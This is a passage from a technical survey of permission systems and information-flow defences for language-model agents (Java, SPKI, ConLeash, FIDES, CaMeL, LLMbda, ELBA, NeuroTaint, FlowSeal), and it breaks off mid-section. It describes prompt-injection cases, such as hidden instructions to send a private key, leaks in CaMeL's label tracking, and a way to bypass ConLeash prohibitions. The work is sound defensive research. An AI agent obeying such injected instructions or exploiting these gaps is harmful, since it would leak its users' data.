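Each enquiry needs a fresh copy of the assistant, because a single assistant handling two customers could send one customer's quote to the other. Suppose it holds capabilities for both quotes and for replying to both customers, and a hidden instruction from the first customer asks for the second customer's quote. The assistant can legitimately use the capability for that quote and the capability to reply to the first customer, but it should not use them together. Hardy's compiler would not make this mistake, because its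 programmer fixed which capability to use for each output. A language model chooses each time, after reading the customer's text.

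## Which earlier systems authorized by comparing permissions?

A capability usually names a single object, so the system has little to compare when a program uses it. But if an approval covers a range of actions, such as "read anything in /project/sales/", the system must test whether each request falls within it. Java had such a test for decades.

### Java permissions

From version 1.2, Java's Security Manager treated all code as untrusted unless somebody had granted it specific permissions. Each permission *p* has a method, *p*.implies(*q*), that returns true when holding *p* is enough to have permission *q* as well, that is, when *q* ⊑ *p*. A file permission consists of a path and a set of actions. The path /tmp/- stands for everything under /tmp, however deep, so permission to read /tmp/- implies permission to read /tmp/scratch/foo but not to write to it.

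Java can combine a program's file permissions to authorize a request that no single permission covers. In an example from the documentation of the *Class FilePermissionCollection*, a program has permission to read /tmp/- (all files under /tmp) and to write to /tmp/scratch/foo. When it asks to read and write /tmp/scratch/foo, Java combines the two permissions and allows the request.

ConLeash instead looks for a single rule that covers everything a call does, so in this case it would ask the user. The prompt is unnecessary here, because reading and writing the file in one call is no more dangerous than doing so in two. But a call that downloads a program and runs it is more dangerous than one that only downloads a program or only runs an installed one, and combining separate approvals would allow it without a prompt.

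### Stack inspection

Code that opens a file may be acting for other code. A running program keeps a call stack, a list of the procedures that have started but not finished, each called by the one before it. When a procedure requests a sensitive operation, Java's Security Manager checks "the permissions of all running code that led up to the operation" (OpenJDK, *JEP 411*, 2021). The operation goes ahead only if every caller has permission for it, so the effective permissions are the intersection of all the callers' permissions.

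Checking the permissions of callers on the stack helps protect trusted libraries from becoming confused deputies. If an untrusted plug-in calls a trusted library to read a private key, the check fails because the plug-in is on the stack and lacks permission to read the key.

Sometimes a library needs to use its own rights on behalf of a caller that has fewer. *JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) gives the example of an application that may not read files but asks Java for the local time. Java's time code has to read a time-zone database to answer. It marks this operation as privileged, so the inspection stops at the time code and ignores its callers. Hardy's compiler could have marked the recording of its statistics as privileged too, and opened the user's debugging file under the ordinary check.

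Stack inspection ignores code that has already finished. Abadi and Fournet pointed out in 2003 that an untrusted plug-in can return a file name to a trusted program, which then deletes the file. The plug-in chose the file but is no longer on the stack when the deletion happens. They proposed basing a program's rights on all the code that has run, including code that has finished. Similarly, a stranger's enquiry influences the sales assistant but would not appear on any stack, because it is never a caller.

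### Why Java abandoned its Security Manager

OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, deprecated the Security Manager in Java 17 and disabled it permanently in Java 24. Its original purpose had largely disappeared because Java no longer supported applets, the small programs that browsers once downloaded and ran. The Security Manager was too much work to use for other programs.

According to OpenJDK, a developer who only wanted to limit which directory an application could read also had to grant permission for every other sensitive operation the application performed, including writing files. Stack inspection added to the work because an application calling a library needed the library's permissions too, even if it had no other use for them. A careful library author could avoid this with privileged operations, but few wanted to learn how. It was easier to grant AllPermission, which makes every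 permission check succeed, according to the Java SE documentation.

Mullan and Buckley report that more than 1,000 methods in Java's libraries had to check permissions, and more than 1,200 had to raise their privileges. The maintainers had to review every change to these methods, although very few applications enabled the Security Manager, and most of those that did gave their code every permission. Mullan and Buckley recommend confining the whole application from outside, with containers or operating system restrictions. Firmstone, in *Why JEP 411 Will Have a Negative Impact on Java Security*, objected to removing the Security Manager on the grounds of least privilege.

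These complaints are about the difficulty of writing and maintaining the permissions, not the correctness of "implies". ConLeash avoids some of this work by building its rules from the user's answers and checking calls at a single interface. But OpenJDK also mentions that some permissions allow a series of safe operations whose combined effect should require a stronger permission, and ConLeash shares this problem.

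### Intersecting certificates in SPKI

SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) puts permissions into signed certificates, so they can pass between organizations. A certificate ⟨*I*, *S*, *D*, *A*, *V*⟩ names an issuer *I* and a subject *S*, usually by their public keys. *D* is true if the subject may delegate the permission, *A* is the authorization itself, called a tag, and *V* gives the dates between which the certificate is valid. Ellison (1999), in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, combines two certificates by the rule

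⟨*I*₁, *S*₁, *D*₁, *A*₁, *V*₁⟩ + ⟨*I*₂, *S*₂, *D*₂, *A*₂, *V*₂⟩ → ⟨*I*₁, *S*₂, *D*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂⟩,

provided that *S*₁ = *I*₂, *D*₁ is true and neither intersection fails.

Suppose the company issues the employee a certificate that lets her read and write everything under /project/ until the end of the year, and lets her delegate this access. She issues the assistant a certificate for reading and deleting under /project/sales/ until Friday. Together, the two certificates let the assistant read under /project/sales/ until Friday. It can't delete anything, because she had no right to delete.

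Tags are lists, and each added element narrows the permission. In Ellison's example, (ftp (host ftp.clark.net)) allows every kind of access to every directory on a file server. Adding (dir /pub/cme) limits access to that directory. The intersection of the two tags is the longer one.

In *A Note On SPKI's Authorisation Syntax*, Bandmann and Dam show that this intersection is a meet. A request *x* falls under an authorization *y* exactly when the intersection of *x* and *y* is *x*. They also show that the set of requests an authorization permits is downward closed.

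The comparison becomes expensive when tags contain alternatives. A simple implementation takes time and memory proportional to the square of the input's size. Bandmann and Dam illustrate the difficulty with two expressions:

- *X* is a list of *a* followed by either *b* or *c*;
- *Y* is either the list (*a* *b*) or the list (*a* *c*).

*X* and *Y* permit the same requests, but a quick test that looks for a single alternative in *Y* covering all of *X* finds none. The test never reports that one authorization covers another when it doesn't, but it misses some cases where it does, so it is sound but incomplete. Bandmann and Dam make it complete by restricting tags so that each list in a set of alternatives has a distinct label. Decisions then take nearly linear time, and all the examples in the SPKI documents already follow the restriction.

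If two approvals are meant to combine, as they do in Java, ConLeash's search for a single covering rule is incomplete in the same sense. This incompleteness causes unnecessary prompts but does not let unapproved calls through.

### Trust management and Datalog

In 1996, Blaze, Feigenbaum and Lacy proposed treating authorization decisions as a general problem of determining whether a set of credentials proves that a request complies with a policy. They called this problem trust management. Credentials in their system, PolicyMaker, could contain programs, and later work showed that the problem is undecidable in its most general form. Several later languages, including Binder and SecPAL, used Datalog, a simple logic language, to keep it decidable.

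A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. For example, a company could have the rules

- may_read(*p*, *f*) if works_in(*p*, sales) and inside(*f*, sales_folder);
- inside(*x*, *z*) if inside(*x*, *y*) and inside(*y*, *z*).

The computer applies the rules to the known facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats this until nothing new appears. It must eventually stop, because plain Datalog rules can only use names already in the program. With *n* names, a relation between *k* things can contain at most *n*ᵏ facts, and every round except the last adds at least one.

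Li and colleagues implement ConLeash's order in Datalog. They store the facts that a single file lies below its folder and that a folder lies below the local machine. A transitivity rule then derives that the file lies below the local machine. ConLeash has six kinds of location, so this relation contains at most 36 pairs.

Li and colleagues say Datalog is guaranteed to terminate, but they run it with Soufflé, which also provides functions that create new numbers and strings. A rule that keeps adding a letter to a string could run forever. The operations they give the language model for writing prohibitions only test existing values, so termination is still guaranteed as long as the model uses no others.

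Plain Datalog is also monotonic, meaning that new facts can add conclusions but never remove them. This suits systems where people present their own credentials, because no one can gain permissions by withholding one.

### Macaroons and Biscuit

Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, are tokens that any holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. They rely on a message authentication code, a short value that only somebody with the right key can compute for a given text. The issuer keeps a secret key *k* and computes sig₀ = MAC(*k*, *id*), where *id* identifies the grant. Anyone who holds the token can add a condition *c* by computing

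sigᵢ = MAC(sigᵢ₋₁, *c*ᵢ)

and passing on the conditions with only the latest signature. The recipient can add another condition but cannot remove the last one, which would require the previous signature. To check a request, the service recomputes the chain from *k* and verifies that the request satisfies every condition.

If the original grant permits the set of requests *G*, and each condition permits the set *C*ᵢ, the token permits *G* ∩ *C*₁ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₙ. The new permission is always a subset of the old one, so nobody has to compare the two. For example, if an employee adds "valid for ten years" to a token that expires on Friday, it still expires on Friday.

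Only someone with the secret key can verify a macaroon. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so any service with the issuer's public key can verify a token. Biscuit expresses conditions in Datalog. A holder may also add facts to a token, but by default the issuer's rules ignore them. Otherwise, a holder could gain access to the price list by adding the fact that she works in sales.

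### Effects in programming languages

Compilers can also compare permissions. In the 1980s, Gifford and Lucassen developed effect systems, which add to the type of code the effects it may have, such as reading or writing memory. If *E* ⊆ *E*′, code with the effects *E* can run wherever the program allows *E*′. A procedure that only reads can therefore replace one that may read and write. Java has a similar rule for the errors a method declares it may raise, under which a version that replaces the method may declare fewer errors but not more.

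Li and colleagues call their order on effects analogous to this. The comparison is the same, but ConLeash's labels are less reliable. An effect system derives a program's effects from its text, and a sound one guarantees that no run will have any others. ConLeash uses a fixed list of effects for standard tools, and known patterns or a language model for unfamiliar ones. It does not prove that a tool labelled {read} only reads.

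Code that has more effects of its own is suitable in fewer places, but the order reverses for the effects it accepts in code it receives. Suppose a program needs a tool that can run any procedure that reads. A tool that can run procedures that read or write will also work, but a tool that accepts only procedures with no effects will not.

### Comparing whole policies with a solver

An administrator who rewrites a policy may want to know whether the new version permits anything the old one did not. If *P* is the condition for the new policy to allow a request and *Q* the condition for the old one, the new policy is no more permissive exactly when no request satisfies

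*P* ∧ ¬*Q*.

A solver either finds such a request or proves that there is none.

For example, the old policy might let sales staff read the price list during office hours, and the new one might let sales staff and contractors read it whenever they are in the building. The solver could produce a contractor in the building at noon, whom only the new policy allows. With the policies swapped, it could produce a saleswoman working from home at noon, whom only the old policy allows, so neither policy subsumes the other.

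Margrave, which Fisler and colleagues described in 2005, compares two versions of an access-control policy and reports which requests would get different decisions under the two. It can also check whether a policy has a property, such as never letting one person both submit and approve an expense claim. It represents policies as decision diagrams, which are graphs that store repeated parts of a truth table only once.

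Amazon's Zelkova translates cloud customers' access policies into logical formulas and checks whether one policy is no more permissive than another. To find out whether strangers can read a customer's files, it can compare the customer's policy with one that permits only trusted access. Cedar, a more recent policy language from Amazon, supports similar checks, but its designers left out features such as loops so that a solver could always give an answer.

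Comparing permissions can be slow even when their conditions are simple. A policy that depends on 30 yes-or-no attributes distinguishes about a billion kinds of request. Solvers avoid checking these one by one, but no known method is fast in every case. Wildcards in names, such as "any file starting with report", make the comparisons Zelkova performs even harder.

If a policy's conditions can be arbitrary programs, no algorithm can compare every pair of policies. The same is true of Datalog with recursive rules, as Shmueli proved in the 1980s. Running a Datalog policy on a given set of facts always terminates, but comparing two policies involves every possible set of facts, and there are infinitely many.

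ConLeash needs only four short comparisons for each rule because its flow summaries contain no conditions such as office hours. Its rules therefore cannot depend on such conditions.

### When a call does more than a ban mentions

Java's Security Manager had no prohibitions, so a developer could not grant every permission except the one to read files. ConLeash has prohibitions, but its order works less well for them than for permissions.

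Permissions are downward closed, but prohibitions should extend upward. If a call that sends out a secret is forbidden, a call that sends out the secret and also runs a program should be forbidden too. But in Li and colleagues' published decision rule for ConLeash, allow and deny rules both apply only to calls below them. ConLeash collects the rules that cover a call and keeps the most specific ones. If these agree, it follows them, and otherwise it asks the user.

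Suppose the employee forbids sending sensitive files to the internet but has also approved a backup script that runs code and uploads such files. Her two rules are

- deny ⟨local, internet, {tainted}, {write}⟩;
- allow ⟨local, internet, {tainted}, {write, execute}⟩.

The table shows what happens to three calls that send or process a sensitive local file and have the internet as their output location.

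| Effects of the call | Rules that cover it | Published rule | If any forbidden effect blocks the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| {write} | both | deny, because the deny rule is more specific | deny |
| {execute} | allow | allow | allow |
| {write, execute} | allow | allow | deny |

The published rule allows the last call, even though it does everything the first one does and more. The prohibition does not cover the call because {write, execute} is not contained in {write}. Without the approval for the backup script, ConLeash would ask the employee about the call, although she has already forbidden what it does.

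The taint component has the same problem. A call that sends the private key together with a harmless brochure has the taint {untainted, tainted}, which is not contained in {tainted}, so adding the brochure takes the call outside the prohibition.

Li and colleagues may not intend this rule to apply to invariants, their term for prohibitions that no approval can override. However, they describe invariants as deny rules in the same policy, and they do not publish the test that matches an invariant to a call. They say only that the Datalog encoding includes invariant checks, and they describe the implemented engine as checking invariants alongside the user's approvals.

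The instructions that Li and colleagues give the language model for translating invariants into Datalog suggest a better test. The model can write conditions such as "this call has the effect *E*". If ConLeash records a separate fact for each effect of a call, a prohibition on the effect "write" would also match a call that both writes and executes. Whether it does depends on the compiled rules, which the paper does not print.

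The paper also says that an incorrect invariant "cannot silently authorize an unsafe action", because the other checks still apply. But if an invariant fails to match the call that writes and executes, the employee's approval of the backup script remains in force and the call runs without a prompt.

### Matching prohibitions by overlap

An approval has to contain everything a call does, but a prohibition should apply if the call does anything forbidden, so it only has to overlap with the call. They overlap if they share at least one data source, one destination, one taint marker and one effect.

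A prohibition stops any call it overlaps, so one that stops a call also stops every call that does more. If prohibitions always override approvals, the permitted calls are downward closed, meaning that any call that does less than a permitted call is also permitted. The approval that covers the permitted call also covers the smaller one, and any prohibition that overlapped the smaller call would have stopped the permitted call too.

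This also handles the case where the employee approves /project/sales/ but forbids /project/sales/contracts/. The prohibition blocks a search of the entire sales folder, which would include the contracts, but the assistant can still search a subfolder of brochures.

Checking for overlap can also block harmless calls. Suppose a call reads a secret file and writes an unrelated greeting. Its summary contains both taint markers and both effects, so the summary overlaps a prohibition on writing sensitive data even though the call writes none. A summary that recorded which data the call read and which it wrote would avoid this.

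### Should a denial always win?

When an approval and a prohibition both apply, the system needs a way to choose between them. Cedar and Amazon's cloud policies use "deny overrides", under which any applicable prohibition takes precedence. Under "most specific rule wins", a narrow rule is an exception to a broader one. XACML, a standard language for access policies, lets policy writers choose among several methods, including deny overrides.

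Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, applies deny overrides to software agents that delegate work to each other. A scope contains permitted resources *R*, actions *A* and classes of data *D*, and a set *X* of pairs of actions that must not occur in the same session. Delegation combines two scopes as follows:

(*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

Permissions shrink and prohibitions accumulate along the chain of agents, so a later agent cannot remove a restriction. A scope could, for example, forbid both reading confidential data and sending external messages in the same session, which would stop the assistant from reading the private key and then emailing it. A user can also name resources that are off limits for the task, and the system checks these before any permission.

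The deny-overrides rule allows no exceptions to a prohibition. If the employee has forbidden sending any sensitive file to outsiders, she cannot approve sending one contract to the customer who signed it without rewriting the prohibition.

If the most specific rule took precedence, she could approve the contract directly. But a hidden instruction could also lead her to approve a single file in a hurry, and that approval would override the broad prohibition meant to protect her. ConLeash's published decision rule would let a narrow approval override an invariant in this way, contrary to the claim that nothing can.

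Sometimes neither rule is more specific. Suppose she allows sending files from /project/sales/ to anyone but forbids sending files from /project/ to outsiders. The approval covers fewer files, but the prohibition covers fewer recipients. If the assistant wants to send a sales brochure to a customer, she is prompted under ConLeash's rule, but the request is refused under deny overrides.

The two methods can work together if invariants override everything, as Li and colleagues intend, and the most specific rule settles conflicts among the user's everyday answers. An employee who refuses access to a folder on Monday and approves one file in it on Tuesday probably means to make an exception. Her everyday refusals would still have to apply to any call that overlaps them, because otherwise a call could avoid a refusal by doing more than she refused.

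## How is information-flow control applied to language-model agents?

Approvals and prohibitions describe only what a call does. Information-flow control can also record what led the assistant to make the call, provided that labels can follow data through a language model. This is harder than following data through an ordinary program. In the statement *c* := *a* + *b*, a compiler can determine that *c* depends only on *a* and *b*. A language model, however, produces its output from its entire context, and nobody can yet reliably tell which parts affected the output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

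### One label for the whole context

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) examines what an agent can still do under this assumption. Its labels combine two orders, trusted ⊑ untrusted and public ⊑ secret. Untrusted is higher than trusted because a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A label can also list the permitted readers instead of using "public" or "secret", and the join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists.

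The employee's request starts out trusted and public. Whenever a tool returns data, the system raises the context's label to its join with the data's label. Every call that the model then proposes gets the context's label, and the system checks it against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies:

- a consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the call and all its arguments are trusted;
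- a call that sends data out may go ahead only if everyone who would receive the data is allowed to read it.

The second policy does not prevent a prompt injection, but it keeps the data from anyone not permitted to read it. On its own, the first policy allows a secret to leave only if no untrusted data influenced the call, which Costa and colleagues describe as a form of robust declassification.

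The sales assistant begins each job by reading a stranger's enquiry, so its context is untrusted from then on. If sending an email counts as a consequential action, the assistant can never reply. Costa and colleagues measured this loss of usefulness on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace chat) tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. Enforcing the policies reduced the share of Slack tasks completed by a simple GPT-4o agent from 93% to 20%, even without an attack.

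### Hiding untrusted data behind variables

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, keeps the context trusted by not showing the model untrusted data. It follows Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, in which one model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted data, while a second, quarantined model reads the data but cannot call tools.

When a tool returns data whose label is not at or below the context's label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can use this name as an argument in a later call, and FIDES then inserts the contents, which keep their own label. If the planning model needs information about the contents, it can have the quarantined model answer a question in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and then inspect the answer.

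Suppose the employee writes, "If the latest enquiry asks for a brochure, send one." The mail server has authenticated the sender's address, so the system treats the address as trusted.

| Step | What the planning model sees | Integrity of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Read the latest enquiry | the sender's address and the name of a variable | trusted |
| Ask the quarantined model whether the enquiry requests a brochure | the name of a second variable | trusted |
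| Inspect the second variable | "yes" | untrusted, but only through a yes or no |
| Email the brochure to the sender | a confirmation | the same |

If the enquiry also contains an instruction to attach the private key, the planning model never receives that instruction. The instruction may influence the quarantined model, but that model can output only yes or no.

Because the answer comes from untrusted text, a strict policy would still refuse the email. FIDES allows an exception by adding the data's type to the label. Types are ordered by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no on the grounds that the text's author controls only one bit. This is a limited form of endorsement. However, the label does not record how many bits have accumulated. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another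 yes-or-no label, so a context with a hundred such answers has the same label as a context with one.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. Explicit secrecy requires that if the exact steps the system performed in a run were repeated with different secrets, the public results would be the same. Secrets may still affect which steps the system chooses.

The assistant could therefore read the confidential credit list and reply only to customers who are not on it, as long as the reply and the address are public. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because noninterference would essentially rule out any call that might write to a public place after a call that might read a secret.

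### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the planning model write its whole plan in advance, as a program in a restricted form of Python. Like FIDES, it puts untrusted tool results into variables, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains. For the employee's request, the program could be:

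1. *enquiry* := the latest enquiry
2. *wanted* := the quarantined model's answer to whether *enquiry* requests a brochure
3. if *wanted*, then email the brochure to the sender of *enquiry*

No line of the program opens the private key, so no hidden instruction can make the program open it. The stranger can influence only the program's values, in this case the answer in the second line.

CaMeL's interpreter runs the program, attaches metadata called "capabilities" to the values and checks it before each tool call. According to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), the checks depend on the data's origin and context. A capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense is a reference that lets its holder use an object. CaMeL's metadata is a label, because it travels with a value and helps determine which calls may use that value, but grants no access itself. The program is the closest thing in CaMeL to a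 short list of classical capabilities, since it limits what the agent can do before the interpreter checks any label.

Garby and colleagues found several leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Like the version of Fenton's machine that raises labels as it runs, CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. It blocks a program that emails an outsider if a bank balance is above some threshold, but not if the program first transfers the result of the comparison to a public variable, as Fenton's program does.

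Another leak is outside the interpreter, where an ordinary Python loop that does not track labels has the model try again when a program fails. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text made the value trusted. Fixing these faults may not be enough; *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that Python's exceptions and its ability to inspect running programs make strong guarantees difficult.

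A plan written in advance is also unsuitable for tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its policy checks, the planning model sometimes solved this task by writing a program that contained an instruction for every tool and used the file's contents to choose among them. Whoever controlled the file could then control the tools, even though the planning model had never read the file.

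### Noninterference for conversations

Garby and colleagues respond with LLMbda, a small programming language in which a program can send a message to a model, receive the reply, and copy or clear the conversation. A program can therefore quarantine untrusted text by making a temporary copy of the conversation, clearing the copy, and having the model read the text there. If the model replies with code, the interpreter can run it, but the program counter starts with the conversation's label, so nothing the code computes can have a lower label unless the code explicitly endorses it.

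One of their examples applies Fenton's leak to a conversation:

1. The program tells the model to remember that *x* is false.
2. If a secret is true, the program tells the model to set *x* to true.
3. The program asks the model for *x*.

If the secret is true, the interpreter stops at the second step, because that step would add to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on the secret. Raising the conversation's label instead would not prevent the leak, because if the secret were false, the conversation would stay public and the model's answer would reveal the secret.

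Stopping can itself reveal something, and a model may give different answers to the same question. The noninterference theorem therefore compares probabilities and makes an allowance for runs that do not finish. Take two starting points that differ only in their secrets. Let μ(*q*) and ν(*q*) be the probabilities that the program finishes and a public observer sees *q*. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs do not finish. The theorem states that there is a function ω with

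μ(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and ν(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*, and Σ ω(*q*) ≤ 1.

Suppose the observer sees "yes" with probability 0.6 for one secret, and "yes" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3 for the other. The theorem allows this difference because ω can be 0.6 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", which add up to 0.9. It does not allow a program to show "yes" with probability 0.9 for one secret and "no" with probability 0.9 for the other, because ω would have to add up to at least 1.8. If the program always finishes, μ and ν must be equal.

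Garby and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Their theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during the run. FIDES's guarantee covers one fixed agent design and excludes information flows through control flow, and CaMeL has no comparable theorem. Garby and colleagues also criticize FIDES's exception for small values, because someone reviewing a run cannot tell an intended exception from a leak.

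In LLMbda, every such exception requires an explicit "endorse" instruction, which a reviewer can find. But the planning model may write these instructions itself, and the language does not prevent it from endorsing too much. The policy also depends on developers labeling data sources correctly and putting a check on every sensitive tool.

To test the language, Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori. It tries its program on simulated tools, whose responses are safe to trust, and corrects any errors before running the program on the real tools. This avoids the leak through repeated attempts that they found in CaMeL.

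### Subagents that keep their tools

Zhou and colleagues' system, ELBA, handles tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. The model writes short Haskell programs, and a type checker rejects invalid ones before they run. A program can call another agent, which reads some data and writes the next program. The LIO library tracks the labels. In one example, a program fetches a page from phony.com and then tries to write the page's contents to the user. The write fails because, after the fetch, the program's current label records that phony.com has influenced it.

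An agent can use untrusted data without lowering its own integrity by running a subagent in a sealed part of the program. For example, the sales assistant could have a subagent read the enquiry, look up products in the public catalogue, and draft a reply. The assistant then passes the sealed draft, without opening it, to the email tool, which checks the recipient and the draft's label.

The quarantined model in FIDES or CaMeL could not have used the catalogue, because it has no tools. ELBA's subagent keeps its tools, but LIO restricts what it can do with them after it has read the enquiry. If a hidden instruction causes the subagent to attempt a payment, the payment tool can reject the call because of the subagent's label. The subagent also cannot avoid its parent's policy by calling another agent, because a parent can tighten the policy for its subagents but not relax it.

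### Results on AgentDojo

The table shows how many tasks each system completed without attacks, with its policy checks off and on, and how many attacks succeeded with the checks on. The range for FIDES is across the four groups of tasks, and the other ranges are across models.

| System and test | Tasks | Models | Completed, checks off | Completed, checks on | Successful attacks, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
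| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | all four groups | GPT-4o | 50–65% | 41–59% | none |
| CaMeL, Garby and colleagues | banking | GPT-5.2, MiMo-v2.5 | 67–71% | 37.5% | none |
| Randori, Garby and colleagues | banking | GPT-5.2, Qwen3.7-plus, MiMo-v2.5 | checks always on | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |
| CaMeL, Zhou and colleagues | Slack | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4, Sonnet 5 | 62–81% | 19–29% | none |
| ELBA, Zhou and colleagues | Slack | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4, Sonnet 5 | 67–86% | 38–48% | none |

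The FIDES results are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2025, replacing GPT-4o with OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, because o1 was better at using variables. The test also favoured the defence, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used, which a company could not know in advance.

The standard attacks hardly test the labels with newer models. The models Zhou and colleagues used resisted every attack even with the checks turned off. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack, a plan for the user's task would never contain the calls the attacker needed.

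Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a model that always obeys injected instructions. Whenever a subagent's input contained one, they removed the subagent's own task and gave it only the input. With the checks off, between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the checks on, the benchmark counted 29 of 2,940 attacks as successes, but Zhou and colleagues reviewed and dismissed all 29, leaving none. This is much better evidence for the labels because it does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. But the checks also reduced the share of tasks that ELBA completed during these attacks from 67–76% to 40–48%.

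Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file. The attacker replaced the file's contents, and the agent's plan had endorsed them. Labels can block this attack only by preventing any such file from determining a payment. When Garby and colleagues removed the agent's ability to endorse data, the attack failed, but the share of tasks completed with Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%.

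Randori completed many more tasks than CaMeL with its checks on, but this does not show that its tracking is more precise, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and can endorse data. There were also only 16 different banking tasks, and the margins of error are about 20 percentage points.

### Following influence more precisely

Agents could complete more tasks if labels recorded only what influenced an output instead of everything that might have. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that identifies the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those messages alone, so the new response needs only their labels. But the choice of messages still depends on the whole context, so it could itself carry some information.

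*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three approaches and presents them all as open research problems. The first is soft labels, which would estimate how much information an output carries about each input. For example, a reply could carry a lot of information about the brochure and very little about the price list. The system would then need a threshold for refusing a call, and an attacker could spread a secret over many replies that each stay below it. The second approach is to remove or change an input and measure how the agent's actions change. The third is to study the model's inner workings and derive a simpler algorithm whose flows are easier to track.

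*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which analyses an agent's log after the run. NeuroTaint reconstructs how data moved between tools, the context and stored memory, including across sessions. For each sensitive call, it checks whether the arguments resemble untrusted text in wording or meaning. If they don't, it replaces the untrusted source with neutral content and tests whether the agent would still have made the call.

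In one NeuroTaint case, a web page tells a programming agent to submit its results to an outside address before running any code, and the agent does so. When a neutral page replaces the original, the agent no longer submits them, so NeuroTaint attributes the submission to the original page. Noninterference also compares runs, but it requires the comparison to hold for all possible inputs, whereas NeuroTaint tests only one replacement.

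On TaintBench, a benchmark of 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues created, NeuroTaint detected 93.5% of the flows, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. NeuroTaint reports a flow only after the call has taken place.

That comparison is weak evidence of how well FIDES prevents attacks. Cai and colleagues treat FIDES as a detector that looks for known paths between tools, and they count the redirected call as one it misses. But in the design Costa and colleagues describe, adding a web page to the context would make it untrusted, and the first policy would then refuse the call if it counted as consequential.

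*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, which uses strict rules to decide when to check a call and a language model to judge what the call reveals. FlowSeal labels private records by origin and owner, and a program outside the agent intercepts every call that writes or shares data. When necessary, a separate model that does not see the conversation compares the outgoing text with the protected records. In tests, 0–3.3% of protected items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, close to the 75.9% completed with the best competing defence.

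One of the attacks in these tests exploits an implicit flow. The attacker gives the agent a list of real and invented facts about someone and asks it to clean up the list. The agent reveals which facts are real by refusing to delete them. In a test with live Gmail and Notion services, leakage from this attack was 34.7% under an earlier defence and zero under FlowSeal. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider, so FlowSeal's labels record who owns a secret but not whether a stranger's text led the agent to act.

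### The label that ConLeash lacks

ConLeash's taint label has the same limitation, because it marks data as sensitive, not as untrusted. Suppose a rule lets the employee's assistant email untainted files from /project/sales/ to outsiders. In one session, she asks it to send a draft contract to a customer. In another, an enquiry contains a hidden instruction to send the same draft. If nobody has marked the draft as sensitive, the two calls have the same flow summary and ConLeash allows both. In FIDES, the first call would come from a trusted context. In the second session, either the instruction would never reach the planning model or the model's context would be untrusted.

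ConLeash could add integrity to its flow summaries as a fifth component, with trusted ⊑ untrusted, without changing its test for subsumption. A rule for trusted calls would then cover the employee's request but not the stranger's, while a rule for untrusted calls would cover both.

Assigning the label would be harder. Every call the assistant makes after reading an enquiry would be untrusted, so the employee's rules for trusted calls would never apply when it answers a customer. She would have to approve each email or create a rule for untrusted calls, and that rule would let the stranger's request through again. To avoid this, ConLeash would have to control what the model reads as well as which calls it makes.

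Asking the user is still useful when variables are not enough. According to Zhou and colleagues, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* extends FIDES by letting users endorse data and approve individual actions. The system can then prompt them only for calls that its policy would otherwise refuse. The employee would not have to confirm a request she had just made to send the contract, but she would receive a prompt if a stranger's enquiry had influenced the call.

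## How are capabilities and scoped permissions applied to language-model agents?

Capabilities and scoped permissions limit what an agent can reach, while labels restrict what it may do with data after reading it. Two recent designs apply capabilities to agents that write short programs instead of making one tool call at a time, because a compiler can check a whole program before any of it runs.

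### Programs whose types list their capabilities

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a server that an agent connects to through MCP. The agent submits code in Scala 3, which has an experimental feature for tracking capabilities. If the code passes the compiler's checks, TACIT runs it. The code can reach files, other programs and the network only through a library that supplies capabilities for them.

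A capability here is an ordinary program value, such as an object for writing to one file. The type of a function lists the capabilities the function may use, and this list is its capture set. A function that takes text, returns text and uses the file object *f* has the type

String ->{*f*} String.

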